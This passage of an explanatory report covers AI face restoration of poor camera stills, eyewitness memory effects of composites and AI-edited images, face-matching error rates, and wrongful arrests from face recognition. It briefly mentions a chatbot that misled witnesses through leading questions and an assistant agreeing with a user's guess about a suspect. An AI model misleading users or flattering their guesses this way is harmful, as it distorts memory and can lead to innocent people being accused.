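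This overlap can't explain the whole gain, because the same recognition software scored both the damaged and the restored pictures. Overlap with the image generator's training data may matter more. If Flux was trained on pictures of these people, it could have restored their faces better than it would a private person's. Ugail and colleagues don't test for either kind of overlap.

### Results from real cameras

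Two studies from late 2026 used real footage and found much smaller effects. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, filmed people indoors with a security camera and took clear reference photographs separately. Software matched each of 1,581 camera images of 130 people to the most similar reference. It was right 62.6% of the time without restoration. With four restorers used as supplied, accuracy was 57.7%, 59.5%, 64.5% and 64.8%, so two made recognition worse and two improved it by about 2 percentage points.

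Further training on artificially damaged copies of the clear photographs raised the best result to 70.1%. Some of that improvement may have come from training on people who were also in the test. Das and colleagues say they kept training and test identities separate, but they describe training images from 223 folders, and the whole dataset has 223 people. Training on the real camera images mostly lowered accuracy, to 3.2% for one restorer. The results for restorers without further training are the most relevant to an assistant, which has no training photographs from the user's camera.

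Everyone in this test had a reference photograph, so a correct match was always available. The live system labels each face with the closest match, and in one demonstration it gave a wrong name with a score of 0.41. Das and colleagues leave measuring false matches to future work.

*Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did take false matches into account. The researchers used video shot from up to kilometres away, in which moving air blurs and warps the face. At a false match rate of 0.1%, restoring the video first lowered the false non-match rate from 37.4% to 36.5%, but restoration slightly worsened two other measures. The right person appeared among the top 20 candidates in 86.5% of searches, down from 87.2%. When the threshold was set so that 1% of searches for people outside the database returned someone, the software missed 51.6% of the people who were in it, up from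 51.2%.

Guo and colleagues got slightly better results from restoration by applying it selectively. They left about 70% of the already clear videos unrestored, and they trained the restorer together with the recognition software so that the restorer learned to preserve the information used for recognition. Together, these changes improved results by an average of about 1 percentage point over unrestored video.

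Many restorers aim to make faces look good rather than to match the right person. *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (2026) describes a contest that ranks entries by how good the restored faces look, provided they pass an identity check. To pass, the restored faces must stay similar enough to the degraded images, with up to ten exceptions allowed among 450 test pictures. The organisers can't reward a closer match to the person's true face, because the check uses only the degraded picture.

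### Whether poor pictures cause false matches

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, used unrestored images to test the common warning that blurred pictures cause false matches. They generated synthetic faces and put 167 in a database. They searched it with 83 faces that were in the database and 84 that were not, after changing the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose or resolution. They repeated the experiment 256 times with fresh samples and kept the threshold that the software's developers recommend.

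Misses became more common as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly became less common, and they peaked near normal quality. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that degradation lowers the similarity between all faces, so fewer pairs of different people reach a fixed threshold. In their discussion section, they say that both kinds of error increase with degradation, which contradicts these results.

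Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions, since both could produce many false positives. A night-time doorbell still may well have low contrast. Black women often had the highest false positive rates. As the pictures got worse, the differences between groups shrank for false positives but grew for misses. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the software had to compare every picture, even when it could no longer detect a face in it.

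Blur can still lead to a wrong name if the search has no threshold. Suppose the right person scores 0.70 and a lookalike 0.30 in a clear photograph, but they score 0.20 and 0.24 in a blurred one (invented figures). With a threshold of 0.42, the software finds the right person in the clear photograph and nobody in the blurred one. Without a threshold, it always returns a candidate list, and the lookalike comes first for the blurred photograph. Many police searches work this way, and so would an assistant that always offered its best guess.

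Restoration could make this worse. It turns a blurred face into a sharp one, and Cuellar and colleagues found that, with a fixed threshold, false positives were most common near normal image quality. Someone who resembles the invented face might then score above the threshold, even though the blurred picture would have matched nobody. Guidance hosted by NIST (2026) notes that a search with an AI-enhanced picture may find the right person or return a false match.

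None of these studies shows how often restoration leads to a false match. Guo and colleagues compare misses at a fixed rate of false matches, so their figures can't show this either. A direct test would restore pictures of people who aren't in the database and count how many reach the threshold set before restoration.

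## What a wrong picture does to a witness's memory

Suppose a neighbour glimpsed the hooded visitor from across the street and later sees an AI-sharpened version of the doorbell still in a group chat. The picture can change her memory of the visitor's face. If the police then show her a lineup, she may have in mind both the face she saw and the one in the picture, which the software partly made up.

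Psychologists have mostly studied this problem with composites, and they distinguish two effects. Building a composite may make it harder, or easier, for a witness to recognise the culprit afterwards. A second witness, who only sees the composite in the news, may choose differently because of it. Someone who sees a restored or unmasked face is in much the same position as the second witness. Someone who describes a face to a chatbot and keeps correcting the result is partly building a composite and partly viewing one.

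### How a later face can interfere

One explanation is source confusion, in which the witness remembers both faces but not where each came from, and chooses whoever feels familiar. The witness is more likely to choose the later face because they saw it more recently and may have looked at it several times. *From Witness to Web Sleuth* (Havard, Strathie and colleagues, 2021) describes a British case, R v Phillips (2020), in which someone showed a social media picture of the defendant to three people who had witnessed a stabbing, before the formal identification. At the trial, the judge asked each witness whether they recognised the defendant from the crime or only from the picture, but a witness with source confusion could answer that question honestly and still be wrong.

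The new face may instead replace the first memory or blend with it. This would be worse, because careful questioning could not bring the original face back. *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kempen's University of Cape Town thesis, looked for signs of blending. Students saw a computer-made face, then either built a composite of it or viewed one. Two days later, they tried to pick out the original from six faces: the original, the composite and four blends of the two. Of the 27 composite viewers who didn't pick the original at first, 8 eventually chose the composite, 6 chose the original, and the other 13 were spread across the four blends. That fits two competing memories somewhat better than a single blended one. However, the faces were very similar, and there was no control group to show what people would have chosen without seeing a composite.

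The third explanation is caution. A composite that doesn't fit the witness's memory may make her doubt herself, so she chooses nobody even though she could still recognise the culprit. Researchers can test this by asking everyone who chose nobody whom they would pick if they had to. If most of them then pick the right person, the memory has survived.

### Building a composite

The most striking evidence of harm comes from *Building face composites can harm lineup identification performance* (Wells, Charman and Olson, 2005). In the first experiment, 150 people each studied a photograph of a face for three minutes, rated it on traits such as intelligence and kindness, and wrote a description. A third then went home, another third built a composite of the face with a computer program called FACES, and the rest looked at a composite that one of the builders had made. Two days later, everyone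 saw a lineup of six photographs that included the person they had studied.

In the control group, which had neither built nor seen a composite, 84% identified the right person. Only 10% of those who had built one did. More than half of the builders chose nobody, but caution explains little of the drop. According to Kempen, even after Wells and colleagues made those people choose a face, only 30% of the builders had picked the right one. In a second experiment, which used a video of a simulated crime, building a composite lowered correct identifications from 60% to 18%, but didn't significantly increase mistaken choices from lineups that didn't include the culprit.

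These results influenced a 2009 model policy from Wisconsin's attorney general, which warned that making a composite can damage a witness's ability to identify the culprit. But the court in State v. Henderson (2011) declined to make a finding on this without more research.

Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021), in *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, combined 23 studies with 2,276 participants. They compared builders with control groups by means of an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If *b* is the share of builders who identify the culprit and *c* the share of the control group who do, then

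odds ratio = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

A value of 1 means building makes no difference, and a value below 1 means it does harm. The first experiment by Wells and colleagues gives (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.84 / 0.16), or about 0.02.

Across all the studies, the odds ratio for correct identifications was 0.67 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.11). Statistical checks flagged both results from Wells and colleagues as outliers, and without them the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.73 to 1.40). In the control groups, where witnesses didn't build a composite, an average of about 66% identified the culprit. From that baseline, the second interval covers anything from a fall to 59% to a rise to 73%, so moderate harm and moderate benefit both remain possible.

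Mistakes in target-absent lineups didn't increase either (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.68 to 1.28). Most of the studies didn't report how often witnesses chose the innocent suspect rather than a filler, so this figure covers both kinds of mistake.

Removing results because they are extreme is always open to objection, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the interval contains 1 even with Wells and colleagues included. An unpublished close replication by Maskow and colleagues (2007) had 120 participants and the same three-minute viewing time. In it, 100% of the control group and 98% of the builders identified the right person. A weakened memory may still be good enough for an easy lineup, so scores this high could hide moderate damage, but not a drop like the one from 84% to 10%.

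Researchers have suggested several reasons for the difference. Dumbell (2008), in *Face composite production effects on witness memory*, thinks that Maskow's lineup faces were easier to tell apart. Kempen adds that Maskow tested people one at a time, which may have made them try harder, while Wells and colleagues tested them together. Tredoux and colleagues say that the first experiment by Wells and colleagues used the same picture for study and for the lineup, which makes the task partly a test of memory for a picture. Dumbell, however, describes both experiments as using different pictures. Even if the pictures were identical, that would help explain why the control group did so well, but not why the builders did so badly.

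Tredoux and colleagues could not explain the gap, and they thought a reviewer who called the original effect implausible might be right. They weren't entirely neutral, since Tredoux had also worked on the failed replication. But 21 results from other experiments average out to almost no effect, and that average is a better guide than two extreme results.

### Seeing someone else's composite

Fewer studies have examined viewing a composite, but their evidence of harm is more consistent. In the first experiment by Wells and colleagues, 44% of participants who had seen a composite identified the right person, about half the rate in the control group. Kempen repeated the experiment with 124 participants, but showed them the face for only five seconds and used a lineup that showed it from a different angle. The table compares the two experiments.

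| Experiment and measure | Control | Saw a composite | Built a composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues: right person | 84% | 44% | 10% |
| Wells and colleagues: chose nobody | 10% | 50% | 58% |
| Wells and colleagues: right person once everyone had to choose | 84–94% | 82% | 30% |
| Kempen: right person | 65% | 37% | 44% |
| Kempen: chose nobody | 23% | 53% | 49% |
| Kempen: right person once everyone had to choose | 74% | 61% | 74% |

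The control group's range in the third row follows from the two rows above it, because only the 10% who chose nobody could have added to the 84%.

In the original experiment, viewing did most of its harm by making witnesses more cautious. Of the 25 viewers who chose nobody, about 19 must have picked the right face when they had to choose. In Kempen's version, viewers were still right less often than the control group after a forced choice (23 of 38, or 61%, against 32 of 43, or 74%), but that gap could easily be chance. Kempen's lineups were also weak, averaging fewer than three plausible faces each. After Kempen removed two lineups in which the culprit stood out, viewers still made significantly fewer correct identifications than the control group, but the difference between builders and the control group was no longer significant.

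This kind of caution can let a guilty person go free, because a witness may recognise the culprit but say nothing. Kempen added lineups without the culprit, which could show whether the caution also protects innocent suspects, but participants saw them only after judging a lineup that included the culprit.

Seeing a composite may also make a witness's confidence less informative. In the first experiment by Wells and colleagues, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was .59 in the control group and .12 among those who saw a composite. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that it was unrelated to accuracy. Two 1994 experiments by Franzen and Sporer, which counted only witnesses who chose someone, gave mixed results. In one, the correlation was .42 without a composite and .12 after a misleading one. In the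 other, the corresponding figures were .00 and .17.

### Choosing the person who looks like the composite

A wrong picture is most dangerous when it leads a witness to an innocent person who resembles it. Sporer and colleagues reviewed ten experiments on the effects of viewing composites. When the lineup included the culprit, witnesses picked the innocent lookalike an average of 24.1% of the time after seeing a misleading composite, compared with 2.7% after seeing an accurate one or none. The experiments were reported too incompletely for a meta-analysis, so these are simple averages that give small and large experiments the same weight.

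Only six experiments contribute to the 24.1%, and some of them made mix-ups easy, for example by adding a moustache to the composite or changing straight hair to curly. Three of the six used 12-person lineups in which three people had the misleading features, so witnesses could make this mistake with any of three people. Franzen and Sporer used six-person lineups with only one such person, which is closer to a real case with one suspect. Their mix-up rates were 12% and 13% after misleading composites, compared with 2% and 5% otherwise. The effect is still there, but about half as large as the average.

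Target-absent lineups matter more for wrongful accusations, but the review has mix-up rates from only three target-absent experiments. In Franzen and Sporer's two, a misleading composite raised mix-ups from 2% (1 of 50 witnesses) to 16% (4 of 25) and from 12% (7 of 59) to 40% (12 of 30). Witnesses who had seen the misleading composite in the second experiment were also more likely to choose someone, so the caution that Wells and colleagues observed did not protect the innocent person. In the third experiment, witnesses saw one photograph instead of a lineup, and mix-ups fell from 19% to 9%.

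That third result comes from Dekle (2006), who found that viewing a composite had no significant effect in either kind of lineup. Participants watched slides of a staged theft and wrote a description of the thief. The next day, some saw a composite made by a police detective, and one version looked more like a filler than like the thief. In target-present lineups, 39% identified the thief after seeing that version, against 45% of the others. Sporer and colleagues call the experiment statistically powerful. But only 62 of the people who saw a target-present lineup gave a definite answer, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

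Describing the thief before seeing a composite may also have protected Dekle's witnesses somewhat. In an experiment by Davies and Jenkins (1985), a misleading composite did much less harm to witnesses who had first answered questions about the culprit's features. Gibling and Davies (1988) found a similar benefit from an interview that guided witnesses back through the event with slides of the scene. Recalling the face first may strengthen the memory or make it easier to notice where the composite differs.

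Writing a description first gives only limited protection. Participants in Wells and colleagues' experiment had also done so, and viewing still halved their correct identifications. Davies and Jenkins warn that a description with missing or wrong features may not protect the witness. Even so, a witness loses nothing by writing down what she remembers before opening an AI-made face, and the police get a record that the picture can't have influenced.

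It is less clear how the timing of the composite matters. Sporer and colleagues suggest that composites may do harm only if the witness sees them shortly before the lineup. But in the experiments by Wells and colleagues and by Kempen, viewers saw the composite soon after the face, two days before the lineup, and still did worse.

Witnesses who saw an accurate composite generally did no better or worse than those who saw none. A good likeness can help the public find a suspect, but a witness who has already seen the culprit apparently gains little from it. Showing her a restored face therefore carries a real risk if the face is wrong, for only a small benefit if it is right.

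### Photographs of the wrong person

Composites in these experiments were often crude. The closest tests of a realistic wrong face use photographs of real people who look like the culprit. Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Detectives*, showed 285 people a 30-second video in which a man steals a handbag in a bar. About 20 minutes later, some of them searched a mock social media site for the thief. One group saw a site with photographs of the thief, and another saw a site with photographs of a lookalike. A control group didn't see the site. A week later, everyone saw a lineup of six photographs.

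When the thief was in the lineup, 11% of those who had seen the lookalike identified the thief, compared with 45% in each of the other groups. More of them chose nobody (56%, compared with 34% of the control group), and more chose a filler (33%, compared with 21%). Elphick and colleagues did not require participants to pick someone, so those who chose nobody may still have remembered the thief's face.

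When the lineup contained the lookalike instead of the thief, about 45% of those who had seen the lookalike's photographs chose someone, compared with 39% of the control group, a difference that was not significant. These figures combine choices of the lookalike with choices of fillers, so they can't show whether the photographs made witnesses more likely to choose him in particular. The study also used only one thief and one lookalike, and another pair might have given a different result.

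Havard and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 120 university staff and found no harm from seeing the lookalike. Their video was three times as long, and 85% of participants who saw a target-present lineup identified the thief. Only 3 of the 39 people who searched a site with the lookalike's photographs had picked him as the thief, though 14 had picked somebody else. Differences in the strength of memory could explain why the two experiments had different results. If so, the neighbour who glimpsed a hooded visitor is more like the participants in Elphick and colleagues' experiment.

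Havard and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which witnesses looked through police photographs before a lineup. Seeing the photographs first lowered correct identifications and led witnesses to choose innocent suspects more often. This is partly due to commitment, the tendency of a witness who has picked someone from the photographs to pick the same person again.

The comparison with AI-made faces is imperfect. A police photograph shows a real person, who may later stand in the lineup. A generated face belongs to nobody, so the lineup can at most contain someone who resembles it, and the picture may bias the witness less towards that person. A restored face also differs from a police photograph because the witness may believe it shows the culprit.

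### Why AI-made faces may do more harm

Older composites usually looked little like the culprit. *Forensic Facial Composites* (Frowd, 2021), a review of composite systems, reports that people correctly named only about 5% of faces that witnesses had built feature by feature a day or two after seeing someone. Newer systems, in which the witness chooses between whole faces, do better. The older composites also looked artificial, and Tredoux and colleagues suggest that this may have protected the memories of the witnesses who built them. A witness is unlikely to mistake an obviously assembled face for a memory of a real one, and misinformation has less effect on people who notice that it conflicts with what they saw.

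A photorealistic face may harm a witness's memory more than an artificial-looking composite does, because it looks like something she could have seen and she may take it for a photograph. Composites still harmed viewers' memory in several experiments, despite looking artificial. In a pilot test for the experiment by Wells and colleagues, people matched the composites to the right face only 25% of the time.

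The amount of detail may matter too. Dumbell compares two studies. In one from the 1970s, working with a sketch artist impaired recognition, while in one from 2002, people who drew the face themselves recognised it slightly more often. Dumbell's explanation is that an artist's realistic sketch has to include details the witness doesn't remember, some of them wrong, while a rough drawing can leave them out. If that is right, a generated face would probably impair recognition too, because it leaves no part of the face blank. But the two studies differed in other ways, and Tredoux and colleagues found no reliable benefit from drawing.

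A realistic picture could also help, because a witness who clearly remembers a broad nose may reject a sharp picture of a narrow one more easily than a vague composite. Sporer and colleagues expect witnesses to discard a picture that obviously conflicts with their memory and to rely more on the picture when their memory has faded. The risk would then be greatest for people who saw the culprit briefly or long ago, and they have the most reason to want a clearer picture.

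Experiments on AI-edited pictures show that realistic changes can alter what people report. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 photographs for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for another two. They were then split into four equal groups. One saw the same photographs again, and another saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of them. The third saw AI-made videos of the original set, and the fourth saw AI-made videos of the altered set. Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures.

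The control group, who saw the original pictures a second time, gave false answers to 18.9% of the questions about those 12 pictures. The rate was 31.4% for people who saw edited pictures (1.67 times as high) and 38.7% for those who saw videos of the edited pictures (2.05 times as high). Edits to people, such as a changed expression or ethnicity, raised the rate from 19% to 42%, or 45% with video, though only a few pictures had such edits. People did not answer "unsure" more often after seeing the edits, so the edits increased errors without making people more cautious. Those who saw the edited videos were more confident in their false answers, at 5.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.5 in the control group.

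The second set of pictures carried the label "AI-enhanced image", and the edits still had an effect. Every group saw the label, so the study can't show whether it reduced errors.

The results support the concern that AI pictures can cause source confusion, since participants may have remembered both versions and mixed up which came first. They are weaker evidence about identifying a culprit, because the pictures were mostly scenes with many details, the test came within minutes, and nobody had to choose a face from a lineup. An assistant's words might also distort memory. MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which a chatbot asked witnesses misleading questions. The chatbot misled witnesses in 36.4% of their responses, and a week later they were still more confident in these false memories than a control group.

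Nobody appears to have published a lineup experiment with AI-made faces of a culprit. Researchers could show people a brief staged crime, then give one group the degraded still, another a wrong AI restoration of it, a third an old-style composite of the same wrong face, and a fourth no picture. Comparing the restoration and composite groups would show whether realism adds to the harm. Half of each group could describe the culprit first, to test whether that protects their memory.

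Some of the lineups would have to leave out the culprit and include an innocent person who resembles the AI-made face, and choices of that person would have to be counted separately from choices of fillers. Existing studies offer parts of this design. Kruisselbrink (2023), in *The impact of social media exposure on eyewitness identification*, combined a staged crime with social media pictures of an innocent suspect. Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and Capodanno (2022) showed people Twitter photographs of either the culprit or an innocent person, then a lineup that contained both, so witnesses who had seen the innocent person's photograph had to choose between that face and the culprit's.

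## How a lookalike is identified with confidence

People who never saw the hooded visitor have no memory of him that a wrong picture could damage, but they can still accuse the wrong person. Suppose someone in the group chat posts a photograph of a man from the next street and asks whether he is the visitor. The others compare it with the doorbell still, and several soon say they are sure. Police investigations that start from a face recognition search can go wrong in much the same way.

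### Comparing the faces of strangers

People recognise their friends in terrible pictures. *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) tested whether they can identify strangers just as well, using footage from a cheap security camera at the entrance to the University of Glasgow's psychology department. Sixty people watched short clips of 10 lecturers walking in, then looked at good photographs of 20 lecturers and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each had been in the clips. Twenty viewers were psychology students whom all the lecturers had taught, 20 were students from other departments, and 20 were police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service.

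The psychology students were very accurate. The other students gave only slightly higher ratings to lecturers they had seen than to those they hadn't, and the police officers did no better.

In a second experiment, the researchers hid the head, the body or the walk of people in similar clips and asked 25 psychology students to name them. Hiding the head reduced accuracy the most by far, so the students had mainly been using the faces, even though the faces were blurred. Across all the clips, including those with hidden heads, the students correctly identified 73% of the lecturers and recognized 92% of the strangers as unfamiliar.

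People often misidentify strangers even in high-quality footage. Burton and colleagues describe tests in which viewers had to find a stranger from high-quality video among ten good photographs taken the same day. Viewers had no time limit and could see all the images at once, but they still chose wrongly about 25% of the time, even when the pose was the same. Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, also found poor accuracy when only half of the sets included the right person, and differences in viewpoint or expression reduced accuracy further. Henderson, Bruce and Burton, in *Matching the Faces of Robbers Captured on Video*, describe the task as highly prone to error with both good and bad security footage.

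Knowing the person matters more. In Bruce, Henderson and colleagues' *Matching identities of familiar and unfamiliar faces caught on CCTV images*, viewers who personally knew the people on video were highly accurate at verifying their identities. A user who says the visitor is her brother therefore deserves more trust than one who says he is a man from the next street whom she has passed a few times.

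Lookalikes make the task harder still. Burton and colleagues cite an experiment in which supermarket cashiers checked shoppers against small photographs on credit cards. The cashiers caught 66% of the frauds when the photograph showed someone who didn't particularly resemble the shopper, but only 36% when it showed a lookalike.

A face search presents its users with lookalikes by design. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

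### When software has already given an answer

Someone who reviews a software match knows what the software decided. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) had people compare pairs of faces that were already labelled, for example as "same" or "different". Most labels were correct, but in all three experiments people were less accurate on the pairs with wrong labels.

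*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how much an earlier decision influences people comparing faces. In the study, 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some saw no earlier decision, while others saw one that supposedly came from a computer or a person. Seeing an earlier decision shifted the ratings by a full step on the response scale. Its supposed source made no difference, although the volunteers trusted people less than computers at this task.

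The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers needed before they called two faces the same, but not how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones. A human check on a software match therefore has some value, but it is biased towards the software's answer, so nobody should count it as an independent second opinion.

These experiments used brief verdicts. A chatbot can also explain why two noses look alike, which might influence people more, or less if the explanation gives them something to check.

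### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose the police search a database of a million people for an unknown man, using software with a false match rate of 0.01%. There is a 60% chance that he is in the database and, if he is, a 28.6% chance that the software misses him. The 28.6% corresponds to Ugail and colleagues' result for shrunken pictures, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

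wrong matches ≈ 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

right matches ≈ 0.60 × (1 − 0.286) ≈ 0.43

share of matches that are right ≈ 0.43 / (100 + 0.43) ≈ 0.4%

This software correctly rejects 99.99% of innocent people, but the database holds so many of them that 99.6% of the software's matches are wrong.

The example treats all matches as equally likely to be correct. In practice, the right person tends to score higher than the others, so the top match is more likely to be right than one picked at random. However, in 57% of such searches the right person isn't among the matches, so the top match is someone else, however high the score.

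Evidence unrelated to the face can make a match much more likely to be right. Suppose the police know that the culprit lives nearby, and that only 1 in 200 people in the database do. Removing everyone else cuts the average number of wrong matches from 100 to about 0.5 and leaves the average number of right ones at 0.43, so a remaining match is right about 46% of the time. Comparing the faces again can't narrow the list as much, because all 100 wrong matches resemble the culprit to some degree.

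### When a witness's confidence means something

When a police lineup is run in what Wixted and Wells (2017) call pristine conditions, a witness's confidence and accuracy are closely related, and a highly confident choice of the suspect is usually right. By the 2010s, many US courts accepted that confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells argue that this view was reasonable when lineups were poor but goes too far for good ones.

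Those conditions are fairly demanding. The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which face is the suspect's and warns the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. The witness states her confidence at once, before anyone reacts to her choice, and she has not been tested on that suspect before.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) replied that readers might wrongly conclude that confidence is useless in all other conditions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they used Wixted and Wells's analyses to show that confidence can still be informative when a lineup falls short. Other researchers think some of the newer claims for confidence are too strong. But Mickes and colleagues agree with Wixted and Wells that a witness's first statement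 of confidence is likely to be more informative than anything the witness says weeks or years later.

Feedback is one reason people become confident in a mistaken identification. Wells and Bradfield (1998), in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*, showed people security video of a gunman and then a lineup that didn't include him, so everyone who chose a face was wrong. The researchers told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Those people later remembered being more certain when they chose, and having a better view of the gunman, than people who were told nothing. A remark like "yes, that's who we thought" in a group chat could have the same effect, and so could an assistant that agrees with a user's guess.

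Repeated viewing can also make a witness confident about a lookalike. A witness who sees a suspect's photograph online, then sees him in a lineup and again in court, may find him more familiar each time and so become more certain. Seeing an earlier picture can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, as it did in the composite experiments.

The third problem arises when the police found the suspect because he resembles the culprit. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of witnesses choose the culprit when he is in a six-person lineup, and 30% choose someone when he is absent. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, he receives a sixth of those choices, so 5% of witnesses pick him. If he is the only close lookalike, perhaps 20% do. The table shows how often a witness who picks the suspect is right.

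| Innocent suspects | Culprit in half of lineups | Culprit in a tenth of lineups |
|---|---|---|
| No more like the culprit than the fillers | 92% | 57% |
| Close lookalikes of the culprit | 75% | 25% |

The bottom right figure comes from 1,000 lineups, of which 100 contain the culprit. In those 100, 60 witnesses choose him. In the other 900, 180 witnesses choose the innocent lookalike, so 60 of the 240 choices, or 25%, are correct. A search of a large database can produce similar conditions, because it returns lookalikes and the culprit may well not be among them.

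Highly confident witnesses are normally more accurate than these averages. Confidence is a weaker sign of accuracy when the suspect is an innocent lookalike, because the lookalike's face can fit the witness's memory almost as well as the culprit's would.

### The Jacksonville Beach case

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, sued several police officials in June 2026 over an arrest that began with a face search. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed on 13 July, describes in detail how the search led to the arrest, but gives only his side. WDEF's *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), a CBS News story, gives his first name as Richard and dates the arrest to 2023. The complaint gives his name as Robert Dwayne Dillon and dates the incident to 2023 and the arrest to 2024.

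On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the security footage and took two photographs of the screen with his phone. The man's face in the photographs was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager later told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer she had seen several times.

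In late November the investigator sent pictures of the man to nearby police agencies. The complaint alleges that he sent the phone photographs, although he had access to the video itself. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, ran them through a face recognition program. On 15 December the investigator noted that the sergeant had reported Dillon as "a 93% match on facial features".

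The investigator called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never been to Jacksonville Beach, though he had passed the exit on the highway. He also described a scar that ran from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, the investigator replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Two days later, a search of licence plate records found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The file then shows no activity until 31 July, when the investigator applied for an arrest warrant.

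The warrant application included the 93% match and the manager's choice. It left out the licence plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance from his home and the fact that the suspect was a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day, and deputies arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August. He spent the night in custody and had to pledge the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (the complaint incorrectly gives 69).

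The police argue that the arrest didn't depend on face recognition alone, because two witnesses had picked Dillon's photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The complaint describes only one such witness and states that nobody showed the girl any photographs. Even if a second witness did pick Dillon, that would have added little, because both witnesses would have been shown the same lookalike's photograph.

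### Which errors were the software's

The software returned an innocent man's photo when given a poor picture. The result was wrong, but the program may have worked as intended, since a search returns similar faces even when the culprit isn't in the database.

The database was large enough that a search was likely to find a lookalike. The sheriff's office had access to several systems, including FACES, which another Florida county runs. In 2022 FACES held more than 38.5 million images. At the false match rate in the example above, a search of that many images would produce about 3,850 wrong matches.

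The 93% was probably the software's similarity score, which is not a probability, but the sergeant chose to call it a match. He allegedly left out how many other candidates there were and how high they scored. After Dillon sued, the sheriff's office that runs FACES said face recognition results are "never 'matches'".

The investigators' errors were more serious, because they had the evidence to correct the software's mistake. A regular customer at a restaurant is unlikely to live 300 miles away. Investigators could have checked older footage for a clearer view of the man, looked for Dillon's scar in the video, or asked McDonald's about mobile orders, since the man apparently hadn't ordered at the counter. The licence plate search was weaker evidence, because Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, but a judge should still have known about it.

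The manager's certainty at the lineup was much weaker independent evidence than it seemed. It was apparently her first test with Dillon's photograph, and she wrote down her confidence at the time, as Wixted and Wells recommend. But the police had chosen Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and they chose the fillers because they resembled Dillon. The test would have been fairer if the fillers had looked as much like the man in the footage as Dillon did. The complaint goes slightly too far in arguing that the manager's choice only repeated the software's error, since she could have chosen nobody.

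Her familiarity with the suspect should have helped, as familiarity helped the Glasgow students. However, seeing a customer several times doesn't make them as familiar as a lecturer, and more than two months had passed.

The Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that called face recognition results "strictly investigative leads". It required officers to make their own identification but did not define independent evidence, so an officer could believe that a lineup built around the match was enough. "I would probably kick you out of my office", the Jacksonville sheriff later said of an officer who relied on a match alone.

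### Other wrongful arrests

In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) reported a second Florida case in September. Sheriff's deputies arrested a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager, whom Payne calls Nick, in front of customers and colleagues in Jacksonville. They wrongly accused him of using the internet to try to entice a 13-year-old girl into sex. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his young daughter for a time.

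The software pointed to the wrong man, but Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, attributes his arrest mainly to the lead officer, who relied on AI instead of fully investigating the crime. The officer hadn't been dishonest, and prosecutors left her off their list of officers whose testimony may be unreliable. A spokesman said the list was generally for dishonesty or arrests, not mistakes.

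A third man, Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville (Action News Jax, *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*). Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

The ACLU's complaint lists 15 publicly known cases of wrongful arrest in the US after police relied on a wrong face recognition result. In more than half, a witness then picked the innocent person from a set of photographs, which shows that witnesses often fail to catch the software's error. The cases can't show how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody knows how many searches the police ran or how many mistakes never became public. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face recognition result followed by a photo lineup.

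### What carries over to an assistant

The software in these cases searched police databases. A chatbot that receives a still from a doorbell camera usually has no such database, so the figure of 100 wrong matches doesn't apply to it. It also has no tested false match rate for that kind of picture, so nobody can calculate how likely its answer is to be right. It may do worse than the police systems, or it may refuse to name anyone.

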